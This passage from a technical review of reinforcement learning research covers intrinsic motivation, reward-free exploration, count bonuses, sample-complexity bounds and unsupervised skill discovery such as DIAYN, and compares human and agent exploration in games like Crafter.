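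Crafter marks meaningful steps as *achievements*, many of which depend on earlier ones. For example, a player must collect enough wood before placing a crafting table. The game combines many states and long chains of steps with partial observation and procedurally generated maps, so researchers can't tell from a poor result which of these features caused it.

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 adults, 26 children aged eight to twelve, and several kinds of agent in a slightly simplified version of the game. The people learned what the buttons did and then played for up to 20 minutes, with no stated goal and no visible score. One type of agent earned a reward at the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar situations, and another for visiting diverse states. A third had a hand-written extrinsic reward for achievements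 and health, and a fourth pressed buttons at random. The researchers trained 13 copies of each learning agent for a million steps, whereas a person takes about 6,000 steps in 20 minutes.

Adults did better than both kinds of intrinsically motivated agent on every exploration score, including the share of achievements unlocked and the share of the map visited. The agents with the hand-written reward beat the intrinsically motivated ones on most scores and matched the adults on average achievements per attempt, the score closest to their own reward. Agents needed more than 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar performance.

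The researchers then calculated how far each player's behaviour fitted three possible objectives:

- *Entropy* measures the diversity of the states a player visited. It equals −Σ p(s) log p(s), where p(s) is the share of time spent in state s.
- *Information gain* depends on how often the player had tried an action in a given state. The total after N attempts is log(1 + N), so the first attempt adds about 0.69 and the tenth only about 0.10.
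- *Empowerment* is added up over all states and estimated from the outcomes that the player had experienced.

People with higher entropy and higher empowerment unlocked more achievements. Information gain was not consistently related to achievements. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can gain a lot of information, by this measure, from trying every button everywhere, even though most buttons usually do nothing. Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues therefore propose that agents might do best when rewarded for diversity early on and for control later.

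These correlations are partly circular. Each state in the calculation included the player's inventory, so collecting a new item, which may itself be an achievement, also produced a new state and tended to raise entropy. The empowerment total likewise grew as a player took more actions that worked. Adults may therefore have scored highly on both measures because they played well, whether or not they were seeking variety or control.

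A good description of successful exploration can also make a poor reward. Agents rewarded for reaching diverse states ended up with lower entropy than the other trained agents. Their reward measured diversity in an abstract representation of the game, whereas the researchers measured it over states simplified to what a person would notice, such as the object in front of the character, and ignored details such as small differences in the position of trees. Two players who both seek variety can therefore behave differently if they measure it differently.

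The participants also had help that the agents lacked, since 77 percent of the children and 54 percent of the adults had played Minecraft before. Some participants talked to themselves as they played, saying things like "I need meat!" Among the ten children who spoke enough to analyse, those who stated goals more often unlocked more achievements (a correlation of 0.8). Putting goals into words may have helped these children play better, or they may simply have been more engaged. Lidayan and colleagues call the result preliminary. Later Crafter agents that get their goals from a language model use a similar idea.

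### What players already know

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured the effect of such background knowledge by removing it. They built a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. They changed the pictures while keeping the layout, the reward and the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version without knowing the goal.

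| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects replaced by plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Background that resembles platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same background, with platforms and ladders that all look different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
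| All of this visual knowledge removed | 20 | 40 |

In the original version, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of 120 reached the key first. Decoy blocks slowed players further, which suggests that people treat any distinct object as worth investigating, even when they don't know what it is. In the hardest version, players' movements looked almost random. Many people gave up, and the researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25 to discourage others from quitting.

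To check whether the new pictures had simply made the game harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a curiosity-driven agent on a game with similar changes. They used a smaller game because the full one was too hard for the agent. Removing the meanings of objects, hiding the objects or disguising the platforms made no significant difference to the agent. It took almost twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network is built to rely on visual similarity. These averages cover only training runs that succeeded, so they don't show whether the changes also made failure more common.

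Knowledge can narrow exploration too. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal, and went straight to her. That ended the game before they could find rewards hidden in the empty space. An agent that moved at random earned almost four times as much reward.

### Curiosity without background knowledge

Part of what people know comes from evolution, and so does their curiosity. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, describe curiosity as the immediate cause of a behaviour whose ultimate cause is evolutionary fitness. Natural selection can preserve a drive that helps on average, even if it does harm in some situations. The rewards that Singh and colleagues found were likewise selected from thousands of candidates, but human curiosity was selected over vastly more lives. A novelty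 bonus that a programmer writes for a new game has not been tested in a comparable way.

Other people also influence how children explore. Ryan and Deci cite evidence that children whose parents support their autonomy explore more spontaneously than children with more controlling parents. A child who finds a cupboard new already sees it as an object with a door that might open, while an agent that starts from raw pixels may find every change of light equally new. Human curiosity is therefore good evidence that a learner with a lot of useful knowledge can do without a reward for each task, but much weaker evidence that novelty or learning progress would be enough for an agent that has to discover what objects are.

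Visual knowledge seems to explain only part of the human advantage. In a simpler game that Dubey and colleagues used as an introduction, people made about 3,000 key presses a minute, by the researchers' count. At that rate, they would have made about 60,000 presses in the 20 minutes they needed for the hardest version of the main game. The curiosity-driven agent needed about 4 million to finish even the simpler game. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that people still had a large advantage after losing most of their visual cues. They still understood gravity and the arrow keys, and expected the game to have a goal. They may also learn more from each attempt, in which case a better intrinsic reward would close only part of the gap.

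## What can be proved about exploring without a reward

It is hard to tell how much curiosity helps a person succeed at an unfamiliar game, because they also bring knowledge that no researcher can fully list. Proofs avoid this problem because they specify everything about the agent and its environment. They show that a novelty bonus can cut some searches from a million attempts to about twenty. They also show that preparing for every possible task takes far more experience as the number of states grows, and that some intrinsic rewards make even a perfect optimiser skip the most informative action.

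### The combination lock

Suppose a lock has n positions in a row and two buttons. At each position, one button moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The correct button varies from position to position, and the agent's only reward is 1 for getting past the last position. An agent that presses buttons at random succeeds on a given attempt with probability (1/2)ⁿ, so it needs 2ⁿ attempts on average, which is 1,024 for n = 10 and about a million for n = 20. The household robot's one-in-a-trillion chance of delivering the cup came from the same calculation, with four actions instead of two.

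Theorists use several versions of this puzzle. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a wrong action ends the episode (one run from the start). In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a wrong action puts the agent on a dead-end path until the episode ends. In both versions, random play needs about 2ⁿ episodes.

A learning agent that explores by taking occasional random actions does no better at first. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018) show in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* that if the agent's value estimates all start at zero, they stay at zero until the agent opens the lock by chance.

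The exponential growth depends on how far a mistake sets the agent back. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) state in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that the time needed to explore by random walk grows exponentially with the size of the environment. This is true of the lock, a hard case in which every wrong button returns the agent to the start. If a wrong button moved the agent back by only one position, random presses would get it through 20 positions in about 400 presses. Lengthening the lock increases the number of steps to the goal and makes the reward sparser, but it adds only one state per step and involves no randomness or partial observation.

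### A bonus for rarely tried actions

In 2008, Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman analysed an agent that adds a bonus to its reward for taking action a in state s:

bonus = β / √N(s, a)

Here N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and β sets the size of the bonus. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a procedure in which the agent uses its records to estimate how the environment responds and adds the bonus to the estimated rewards. The agent then works out the best policy for this optimistic model and follows it, which gives it more records. The formula is undefined when N is zero, so suppose the agent assigns any untried action the highest possible value.

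Take a lock with three positions and the code A, B, B. With bad luck at every position, the search goes like this:

| Attempt | Buttons pressed | What the agent finds out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B is wrong at position 1 |
| 2 | A, A | A is right at position 1 and wrong at position 2 |
| 3 | A, B, A | B is right at position 2, and A is wrong at position 3 |
| 4 | A, B, B | The lock opens |

At the start of the third attempt, the agent has pressed both buttons once at position 1, so both have the same bonus there. It presses A because its records show that A leads to position 2, where it has never tried B. An agent that compared only the bonuses for its next action would have no reason to prefer A. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) uses the term *deep exploration* for considering how an action enables the agent to learn more later.

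An agent that searches this way makes at most one mistake per position, so it needs at most n + 1 attempts. For n = 20, that is 21 attempts instead of a million. The agent does not use the reward at the end, so it would search the same way without one.

The table assumes that one failure is enough to rule out a button. If the lock sometimes jammed at random, the agent would have to try a button several times before giving up on it, which is why the bonus fades gradually. The bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√N because the typical error in an average of N random results does too, so four times as many tries halve both. If β is large enough, the agent rarely underestimates an action. Either its optimistic plan works, or the plan fails and the agent gains experience with something it had rarely tried. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents Kolter and Ng's theorem that, for any bonus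 shrinking faster than 1/√N, there is an environment where the agent has more than a 15 percent chance of continuing to fall short of the best policy.

The bonus also works for agents that don't build a model of their environment. Jin and colleagues proved that Q-learning, which only keeps a table of estimated action values, can find a nearly optimal policy with a number of samples proportional to the number of states. Their agent starts with the highest possible estimates and gives recent experience more weight than old experience. They call this weighting essential, since earlier guarantees for similar methods required exponentially many samples.

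A guarantee can be much weaker than the agent's actual performance. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* proves that an agent with a count bonus has a total shortfall, compared with the best policy, of at most about

H·S·√(A·T)

apart from constants and logarithms. Here H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. For the average shortfall to fall to 0.1 on a 20-step lock, this formula requires about 39 million episodes, which is more than random play needs to find the reward. On a 40-step lock it requires about 560 million, against a trillion for random play. The formula covers the hardest environments with that many states, and the lock is not one of them for an agent with a count bonus.

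### Preparing for every possible task

Unlike the lock, which has a single goal, reward-free pretraining has to prepare an agent for goals it hasn't been given yet. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much experience this requires. Their agent first explores for a number of episodes without reward. It then receives a reward function, possibly designed by an adversary, and has to compute a good policy using only the data it collected.

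A policy is *ε-optimal* if its expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. Jin and colleagues give an algorithm that, with probability at least 1 − p, finds ε-optimal policies for any number of reward functions after at most

c · [H⁵S²Aι / ε² + S⁴AH⁷ι³ / ε]

episodes of exploration, where c is a constant and ι = log(SAH/(pε)). They also prove a lower bound: no algorithm can give this guarantee for every environment with fewer than about S²AH²/ε² episodes. An agent that knows the reward while it explores needs only about SAH²/ε². The table leaves out the factor AH²/ε², which the last two expressions share.

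| Number of states | Cost with one known reward (S) | Cost of preparing for every reward (S²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

With 100 times as many states, the agent needs 100 times as much experience to learn a known reward and 10,000 times as much to prepare for every possible reward. If it has four actions, 20 steps per episode and a target of ε = 0.25, the factor shared by both cases is 25,600. Preparing for every reward then takes roughly 256 million episodes with 100 states and 2.6 trillion with 10,000, up to a constant.

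The extra factor of S arises because an agent that doesn't know the reward has to know more about each action. With a known reward, it needs only one number for each action in each state, the average value of the states the action leads to. If the reward could be anything, the agent needs the probability of every possible next state, and there may be S of those.

Suppose a button sends the agent to one of 100 rooms, each with probability 0.01, and the agent presses it 10,000 times to estimate these probabilities. Its estimate for any single room will be off by about 0.0008. If the agent knows that the reward is 1 in 50 particular rooms and 0 in the others, its estimate of the average reward will be off by about 0.004. But a guarantee that holds for every possible reward must also hold when the reward is 1 in exactly the rooms whose probabilities the agent has overestimated. In that case the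 overestimates add up to about 0.04, which is ten times as large. Because errors shrink with the square root of the number of presses, the agent needs 100 times as many presses to reduce this error to 0.004.

The lower bound combines many such buttons. A branching path leads to n rooms, and each action there leads to one of 2n final rooms, with unknown probabilities. Each of the n rooms is the one worth visiting under some reward function, so the agent has to learn the probabilities in all of them. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) still builds its lower bound on the one-room version of this example.

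For each state and each time step, the algorithm that Jin and colleagues use sets a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, rather than rewarding novelty directly. It learns policies for getting there, then collects data with a random mixture of all these policies. It can ignore states that no policy has more than a tiny chance of reaching, since they hardly affect the expected reward.

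The algorithm's guarantee comes close to the lower bound only at extreme accuracy. For S = 100 and H = 20, the S⁴ term is larger unless ε is below about one in four billion. Later algorithms did better. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists one by Ménard and colleagues that needs about SAH(S + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes, where δ is the probability of failure. That number still grows with S² once S is large. Their algorithm uses a bonus of 1/N instead of 1/√N, which is consistent with Kolter and Ng's theorem because the theorem is about agents that weigh the bonus against a task reward.

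Preparing for every reward can save experience if the designer has enough tasks. In an environment with S states, learning each task separately takes about S units of experience per task, and a reward-free phase takes about S². The reward-free phase therefore starts to save experience after roughly S tasks, which is 10,000 tasks in an environment with 10,000 states.

Few designers need an agent that is ready for every possible task, and a designer who can say even roughly what the agent might have to do can save a great deal of exploration. Jin and colleagues left open whether an agent could explore less if it only had to prepare for a fixed list of rewards that it can't see while exploring. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* cites a result by Zhang and colleagues in which the exploration needed for N such rewards is proportional to S·log(N), instead of the S² needed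 for every possible reward. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so with 10,000 states, preparing for a million listed tasks takes about 14 times as much exploration as preparing for one, if one ignores differences in the powers of H. Preparing for every task takes 10,000 times as much.

These bounds also assume that the agent learns nothing about one state from experience in another. In a *linear* environment, weighted sums of d known features of the state and action give both the reward and the probabilities of what happens next. The amount of experience needed then depends on d instead of S. If 50 features were enough to describe an environment with 10,000 states, the bound would use 50 in place of 10,000. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that, in this setting, an agent needs no more experience when it doesn't know the reward than when it does.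 But the theory assumes that the agent has the right features from the start. A robot with a camera has to find them, and the proof doesn't cover the experience needed to do so.

### Irrelevant objects

An agent that counts visits to whole states can't benefit from such structure. A room with k two-state objects, such as lamps that are on or off, has 2ᵏ possible configurations, which is 1,024 for k = 10 and about 1.07 billion for k = 30. If a later task depends on only two of the objects, a stove and a tap, only four situations matter. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that all unvisited states have the same visit count and therefore the same bonus. The agent therefore gets the same bonus for a new arrangement of lamps as for lighting the stove for the first time.

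If one press flips one object, the agent can visit every configuration exactly once. At one press per second, this takes 17 minutes with ten objects and 34 years with 30. Each of the four situations that matter occurs in 256 configurations with ten objects and in 268 million with 30. The agent earns a first-visit bonus for every configuration, although it has nothing more to learn for the task after the first few.

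If all objects are equally easy to flip, the agent will probably come across the four situations early on. Irrelevant objects delay it more when the relevant ones are harder to operate. Suppose the stove and the tap each require ten correct presses in a row, while each lamp requires one. An agent that wants to reach as many new configurations as it can, as soon as possible, will first run through every arrangement of the lamps. With ten objects in total, this delays it by about four minutes. With 30, the delay is eight and a half years, even though the stove still requires only ten presses. Only the number of states has changed. The environment still has no randomness, the agent still sees everything, and the task's reward is as sparse as before.

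The agent could avoid most of the problem by counting how often it had seen each pair of objects in each of their four joint states. It would then have 180 counts with ten objects and 1,740 with 30. These counts would be enough to find every situation relevant to a task that depends on two objects. But someone has to tell the agent what the objects are and how many of them a task might involve.

### The alarm environment

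Intrinsic rewards can also fail in an environment with very few actions and observations. Viteri and colleagues describe one such environment, a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring one day. The agent has three actions, one for inspecting the machine and two for playing with its display, and it can receive four observations, numbered 0 to 3. Its first action permanently puts it in either inspection or play mode. If the agent inspects, it immediately learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then shows only 0. If it plays, its buttons control a digit on the display and a fair coin determines the colour. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes.

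Viteri and colleagues compare how much two policies explore by asking whether an agent could use the history from one to produce a convincing imitation of the history from the other. An agent that inspected can imitate the history of one that played, because it knows the rule behind the display and can make up digits and colours with the right probabilities. It can copy the alarm signal from its own records. An agent that played can't imitate the inspection. Even after 1,000 silent ticks, the alarm may still ring on the next one, so the agent can only guess whether it ever will. Inspection is therefore strictly better by this standard, but policies that maximise surprise, empowerment or the count-based bonus still skip it.

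For *surprise*, the difference comes from the display's colours. The first observation carries two bits of surprise on average in both modes, because the agent considers an alarm and no alarm equally likely and a coin flip determines the colour. After that, the playing agent gets about one bit from each new colour, and the inspecting agent gets none. The display is a noisy television whose odds the agent already knows. The result holds for any discount factor between 0 and 1.

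*Empowerment* leads to the same choice for a different reason. In play mode the agent can choose between two digits, which gives it one bit of influence over the next display observation. After an inspection its buttons have no effect, so an agent that maximises empowerment has no reason to inspect, even though inspecting provides knowledge.

The *count-based* reward in this example is 1/√(n + 1) for an observation that the agent has seen n times before. After an inspection, nearly all observations are 0, so the agent earns at most about 16 over 64 observations, the shortest run that the proof covers. An agent that plays and alternates between the buttons sees all four numbers regularly and earns about 24.

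This is consistent with the success of the count bonus on the lock, because the two agents count different things. The lock agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, so an untried inspection would have the largest bonus. It also returns to the start after every attempt. The agent in the alarm environment counts only what it observes, and it has a single run with no restarts.

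Two rewards for changes in belief do better, because policies that maximise either one choose the inspection for any finite number of steps and any discount factor below 1. The first is *information gain*, here the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in. The second is the Brier reward, which adds up the squared changes in the agent's probabilities. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) also supports the case for information gain, by proving that bonuses of this kind shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain about its environment, even if outcomes remain random.

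How an agent measures changes in belief also affects what it prefers to learn. Viteri and colleagues describe a choice between learning four random bits at once and learning three of them one after another but never the fourth. At first the agent gives each of the 16 possible worlds a probability of 1/16. If it learns all four bits at once, one probability rises to 1 and the others fall to 0, so the absolute changes add up to 1.875. If it learns one bit at a time, the changes add up to 1 at each step and 3 in total. An agent rewarded for absolute changes in probability therefore prefers to learn less. Information gain ranks the options correctly, because it is 4 bits for the first and 3 for the second.

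But an agent can also maximize information gain without making the inspection. If it sums its information gain over unlimited time without discounting, every policy in the alarm environment yields the same two bits. An agent that keeps playing becomes ever more confident that the alarm will stay silent, and its average uncertainty approaches zero even though it is never certain. Viteri and colleagues prove that if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each of them some probability, a policy that explores strictly better than another always has higher total information gain.

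They also construct a score that rises with every strict improvement in exploration, however many worlds are possible, but in general no algorithm can compute such a score for every policy. In a planning study with 22 sets of four or eight worlds, a simplified version of the score did better than the Brier reward in 18 sets and worse in two. The practical advantage is uncertain because there were no wins over the Brier reward in an earlier benchmark of theirs.

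The alarm example depends partly on infinity. If the alarm could ring only within the first 100 ticks, an agent that played could wait and find out. Other examples in the paper don't depend on infinity. In one with three states and a single unknown bit, a policy that maximises the diversity of visited states moves to a random state that reveals nothing about the bit, and stays there. Size can't be the cause of the failure in such a small environment. A designer who saw the same behaviour in a large game might blame the game's size when the reward was the cause.

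### From ideal agents to trained networks

Viteri and colleagues study policies that are already optimal for their rewards, and do not consider how an agent would learn them. A neural network may press the inspection button by accident during training. If it trains on many copies of the machine, its training data may contain the answer even if its final policy skips the inspection. The network may also never find the optimal policy. The proofs show which behaviour is optimal for a reward, and a network that trains for longer may come closer to it.

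The guarantees for count bonuses, by contrast, cover the learning process, but only for agents that keep an exact count for every state and action. A robot with a camera may never see the same image twice, so it needs a network to estimate which images are similar, and the proofs don't cover that network's errors. Jin and colleagues list extending their results to learned approximations as future work. The lower bounds don't transfer easily either, because they describe the hardest environments with S states. A real house is far more regular, and a network might exploit that.

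An experiment in *PC-PG* (2020) shows what can go wrong when a network replaces the table of counts. The agent's first action takes it into one of two long combination locks. Random play reaches the end of a lock of length H with probability 10⁻ᴴ, and each correct step carries a small penalty, while a dead end carries none. To be sure of finding the best reward, the agent has to reach the end of one lock and then explore the other. The agent used a network trained with a standard algorithm and a novelty bonus. Its input gave the exact lock, position and time step, so it had no difficulty recognising where it was. It reached the end of one lock, which random play would almost never do, but succeeded at the whole task only about half the time. An agent with a table of counts would still have had a large bonus for exploring the lock it hadn't tried.

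## Whether skills learned without a task are useful later

An agent can explore well and still learn nothing that anyone needs. A household robot could learn a hundred behaviours during a month of reward-free pretraining, none of which involves a cup. The main reason to expect this is that a robot can perform far more distinguishable behaviours than people will ever ask for, since even holding its gripper at a slightly different angle counts as a different behaviour. A reward for diversity doesn't favour the few useful behaviours over the rest, so a robot with time to learn only a limited number of skills will spend most of that time on useless ones.

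Suppose one in 1,000 distinguishable behaviours is useful and the robot learns skills at random. With 10 skills, it has about a 1 percent chance of learning at least one useful behaviour. With 100, the chance is still only about 10 percent.

Experiments partly support this argument. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared no pretraining with pretraining by Diversity Is All You Need (DIAYN), which rewards skills for being easy to tell apart. On later tasks, DIAYN roughly doubled the average score of a simulated four-legged robot but cut that of a simulated arm by more than 80 percent. Pretraining can help even when no skill solves the task. For example, a robot that already rolls in curves may need little further training to reach the sink.

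### How DIAYN works

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Is All You Need*, train two neural networks together. One is the policy, which receives a skill label z along with the current state s. The other is a classifier, which estimates the label from the state. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent draws a label at random, say from 1 to 10, and keeps it for a whole episode.
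2. The agent acts, and the classifier computes q(z|s), its estimated probability for the true label, in each state along the way.
3. For each state, the agent receives the reward r = log q(z|s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing that label.
4. The classifier trains to identify labels better, and the policy trains to earn more reward.

With ten labels, p(z) is 1/10. Using natural logarithms, the reward is 0 if the classifier can only guess, 1.61 if it gives the true label a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if it is certain. Subtracting log p(z) adds the same amount in every state, so it doesn't change which states earn more, but it keeps the reward from being negative when the classifier does at least as well as chance. Without this term, an agent might do best by ending each episode as soon as possible.

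The reward comes from a broader objective:

I(S; Z) + H[A | S] − I(A; Z | S) = H[Z] − H[Z | S] + H[A | S, Z]

S, A and Z stand for states, actions and labels, I is mutual information, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term on the left rewards states that reveal the label, the second rewards variety in the actions, and the third penalizes actions that reveal the label when the state does not. Eysenbach and colleagues focus on states because an observer can't tell how hard an arm is gripping a cup if the cup doesn't move.

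On the right, H[Z] is constant because every label is equally likely. The term −H[Z | S] is the average of log p(z|s), where p(z|s) is the true probability of the label given the state. The agent can't compute that probability, so it uses the classifier's estimate. This gives a lower bound on the objective, and training raises the bound. The last term rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable.

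### Why small differences are enough

Suppose the robot has ten labels and one arm joint that it can hold at any angle. It holds the joint at 0° for label 1, at 1° for label 2, and so on up to 9° for label 10. If its sensor is accurate to a tenth of a degree, the classifier can identify every label with certainty, and each skill earns the maximum reward of 2.30 per step. Carrying a cup to ten different rooms can't earn more per step, and would probably earn less, because the classifier can't identify the robot's destination at the start of each trip.

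Eysenbach and colleagues recognised this problem and addressed it by rewarding random actions. If random actions make the joint wobble by up to 3° in either direction, neighbouring poses must be more than 6° apart to avoid overlapping. The ten poses then span more than 54° instead of 9°, but the agent still learns only to hold poses.

"Diversity Is All You Need" analyses two skills learned on a square grid. Without a reward for random actions, the skills get the maximum score whether each wanders over its own half of the grid or they stand still in different cells, because the classifier can identify every label in both cases. Rewarding random actions favours wandering. It also favours short borders between the areas that different skills occupy, because a random step across a border can make the classifier misidentify the skill. In a house with two rooms joined by a door, the agent would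 therefore tend to learn one skill per room. This mild preference for structure might well be useful later, so the claim that diversity rewards favour nothing useful is a little too strong.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) identify a more general cause in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*. Mutual information stays the same under any reversible transformation of the states. If the robot multiplied all its joint angles by 36, spreading the poses from 0° to 324°, the states would carry the same amount of information about the labels. An agent therefore has no incentive to travel farther once its skills are distinguishable.

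Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional maze, in which agents learned ten skills over 250,000 steps. DIAYN's skills followed clearly separate paths, but none reached the right-hand side of the maze. Their own method, SD3, adds a reward for exploration. Without that reward, SD3 also learned distinct skills that left parts of the maze unexplored.

The original DIAYN experiments were more encouraging. A simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, flip, and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but never in a straight line. When Park and colleagues trained DIAYN on the same two bodies, however, they found that it learned only poses, with little change in the robot's location. Whether DIAYN learns to move may therefore depend on details of the set-up.

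### What a set of skills can cover

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proves that adding more labels generally won't produce a skill that fits the task when a method maximises the mutual information between skills and states.

A policy can be described by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. In a house with three rooms, one policy might have the shares (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If the reward depends only on the room, a policy's expected reward is the sum of the three room rewards weighted by these shares. The possible shares form a shape with flat sides, and for any such reward, at least one best policy lies at a corner. If travel takes no time, the corners are the policies that stay in one room throughout, with shares (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

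Skills that maximise mutual information also lie at corners, and each corner is optimal for some reward, so each of these skills is useful for at least one task. But that task could be standing in a particular spot in the bedroom, which people may never want the agent to do.

The number of skills is a more serious limit. An environment with |S| states and |A| actions can have up to |A|^|S| corners, but these methods learn at most |S| distinct skills. With ten states and four actions, they learn at most ten skills for up to 1,048,576 corners. Any further labels duplicate existing skills.

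The limit arises because all the learned skills must be equally far from their average. The average has |S| − 1 free numbers, since its shares add up to 1, and the common distance is one more unknown. Each skill adds an equation, so after |S| skills, another generally can't satisfy the equations. The proof assumes perfect optimisation and that the corners don't lie at equal distances by coincidence. The number of distinct skills can also be smaller than |S|, as in one of the examples, which has three states but only two distinct skills.

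Choosing the best skill from the set will therefore give poor results for many rewards. The average of the skills is more promising as a starting point for further learning. Eysenbach and colleagues measure how far a policy with shares ρ is from a starting point ρ₀ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(ρ ‖ ρ₀) = Σ ρ(s) log [ρ(s) / ρ₀(s)]

In the three-room house, the average of the three corner policies is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and its distance from each is log 3, or about 1.10. If the robot instead starts with 80 percent of its time in the kitchen and 10 percent in each of the other rooms, the distance is 0.22 for a kitchen task but 2.30 for a task elsewhere. The even split has the smallest worst-case distance. The main theorem extends this result to learning. For the least favourable reward, starting from the skills' average minimises the sum of the distance the policy moves and the reward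 it still misses after adapting.

The guarantee has two limits. It concerns the worst case, so a designer who expects mostly kitchen tasks would do better with the uneven start. It also assumes that the agent can adjust its shares of time directly, without learning which actions would change them. Eysenbach and colleagues call this model of learning "somewhat unrealistic and idealized". In a large house, finding out which actions lead to the kitchen may be most of what the agent has to learn.

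### Transfer tests on simulated robots

"Diversity Is All You Need" (DIAYN, 2018) tested transfer by picking the skill that already earned the most reward on a task and training it further. On the half-cheetah, the ant and a one-legged hopper, learning was faster than from random network weights. The test favoured DIAYN in two ways. Picking the best skill requires the task reward, and the learning curves left out the pretraining steps, on the assumption that these didn't need counting or that many later tasks would reuse the same pretraining.

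The skills were also useful in combination. In one test, the ant had to visit five waypoints in order and received a reward only on reaching each one. A second policy that chose a skill every 100 steps did better than several standard methods without skills. The researchers improved performance further by letting the classifier see only the ant's centre of mass, which gave the agent a hint about the task because skills then had to differ in where they took the ant.

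*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, a shared test with twelve tasks, four for each of three simulated robots. A two-legged walker has to stand, walk, run and flip, a four-legged robot has to stand, walk, run and jump, and an arm has to reach four different positions. Each agent practises for 2 million steps with an intrinsic reward and then has 100,000 steps to learn a task. A score of 100 percent means matching an agent that trained on the task itself for 2 million steps.

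The comparison covered eight methods, each run with ten random seeds and the same underlying learning algorithm. The best methods reached 40 to 70 percent. When agents received exact measurements of the robot's position and movement, starting from random weights worked about as well as most kinds of pretraining. Pretraining had a clearer advantage with camera images, although most methods scored 20 to 50 percent lower with images than with exact measurements. DIAYN and the two other methods that learn skills did worse as a group than methods that reward prediction error or varied states.

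Longer pretraining often failed to improve later performance. The researchers plotted later performance against pretraining length for every combination of three types of method, three robots and two kinds of input (measurements and images). In 9 of these 18 plots, performance stayed flat or declined. Each robot and its surroundings stayed the same, so the plots show a stall over training time rather than with environment size. Switching from measurements to images also left the environment the same and changed only what the agent observed.

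Some of the difficulty with images came from the learning algorithm. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports that several kinds of unsupervised pretraining work well when the agent also learns a *world model*, a network that predicts the consequences of actions. The agent can then practise inside the model and use it to plan. Poor transfer in the original benchmark therefore does not always show that the skills were useless.

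### A test in grid worlds

*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) studied whether diverse skills help an agent find a rare reward, using four worlds from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The four were an empty room, a group of four rooms, a room with a locked door and a key, and a room with two doors to open in the right order. All but the empty room had a new layout in each episode. The agent saw only a patch of seven by seven cells and earned a reward only when it completed the task.

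The researchers compared a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with four versions that each encouraged a different kind of diversity:

- a count bonus for rarely seen observations
- a prediction-error reward
- a reward for random actions
- DIAYN with ten skills

Each version trained for 40 million steps with five random seeds. DIAYN spent the first 25 million steps on skills and the last 15 million on the task, while the other versions trained on the task throughout.

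When the agent received a symbolic description of each cell, it learned fastest with the count bonus. When it received images, it performed poorly with that bonus in most of the worlds, even with a technique that groups similar images before counting them. Rewarding random actions was somewhat more robust. With both kinds of input, DIAYN ended with lower average returns than plain PPO.

DIAYN's results in the empty room suggest that pretraining can do harm. With symbolic input, an untrained PPO agent first reached the goal after about 15,000 steps on average. The DIAYN agent first reached it after about 13,000 steps of pretraining, without a task reward. When it then started on the task with its learned skills, it needed about a million steps to find the goal again. This figure varied enormously between runs, so a few bad ones may account for much of it, but it fits the researchers' suggestion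 that DIAYN produces static skills that are hard to adapt.

In one exception, the DIAYN agent found the goal sooner than any other agent in the four-room world with symbolic input, perhaps because a skill learned in one room also works in the next. It also visited more positions than the other agents in three of the four worlds, but unevenly, often concentrating on corners and other places that are easy to recognise. In the locked-door world, it never reached the goal during pretraining, because that requires picking up the key, opening the door and walking to the goal in that order.

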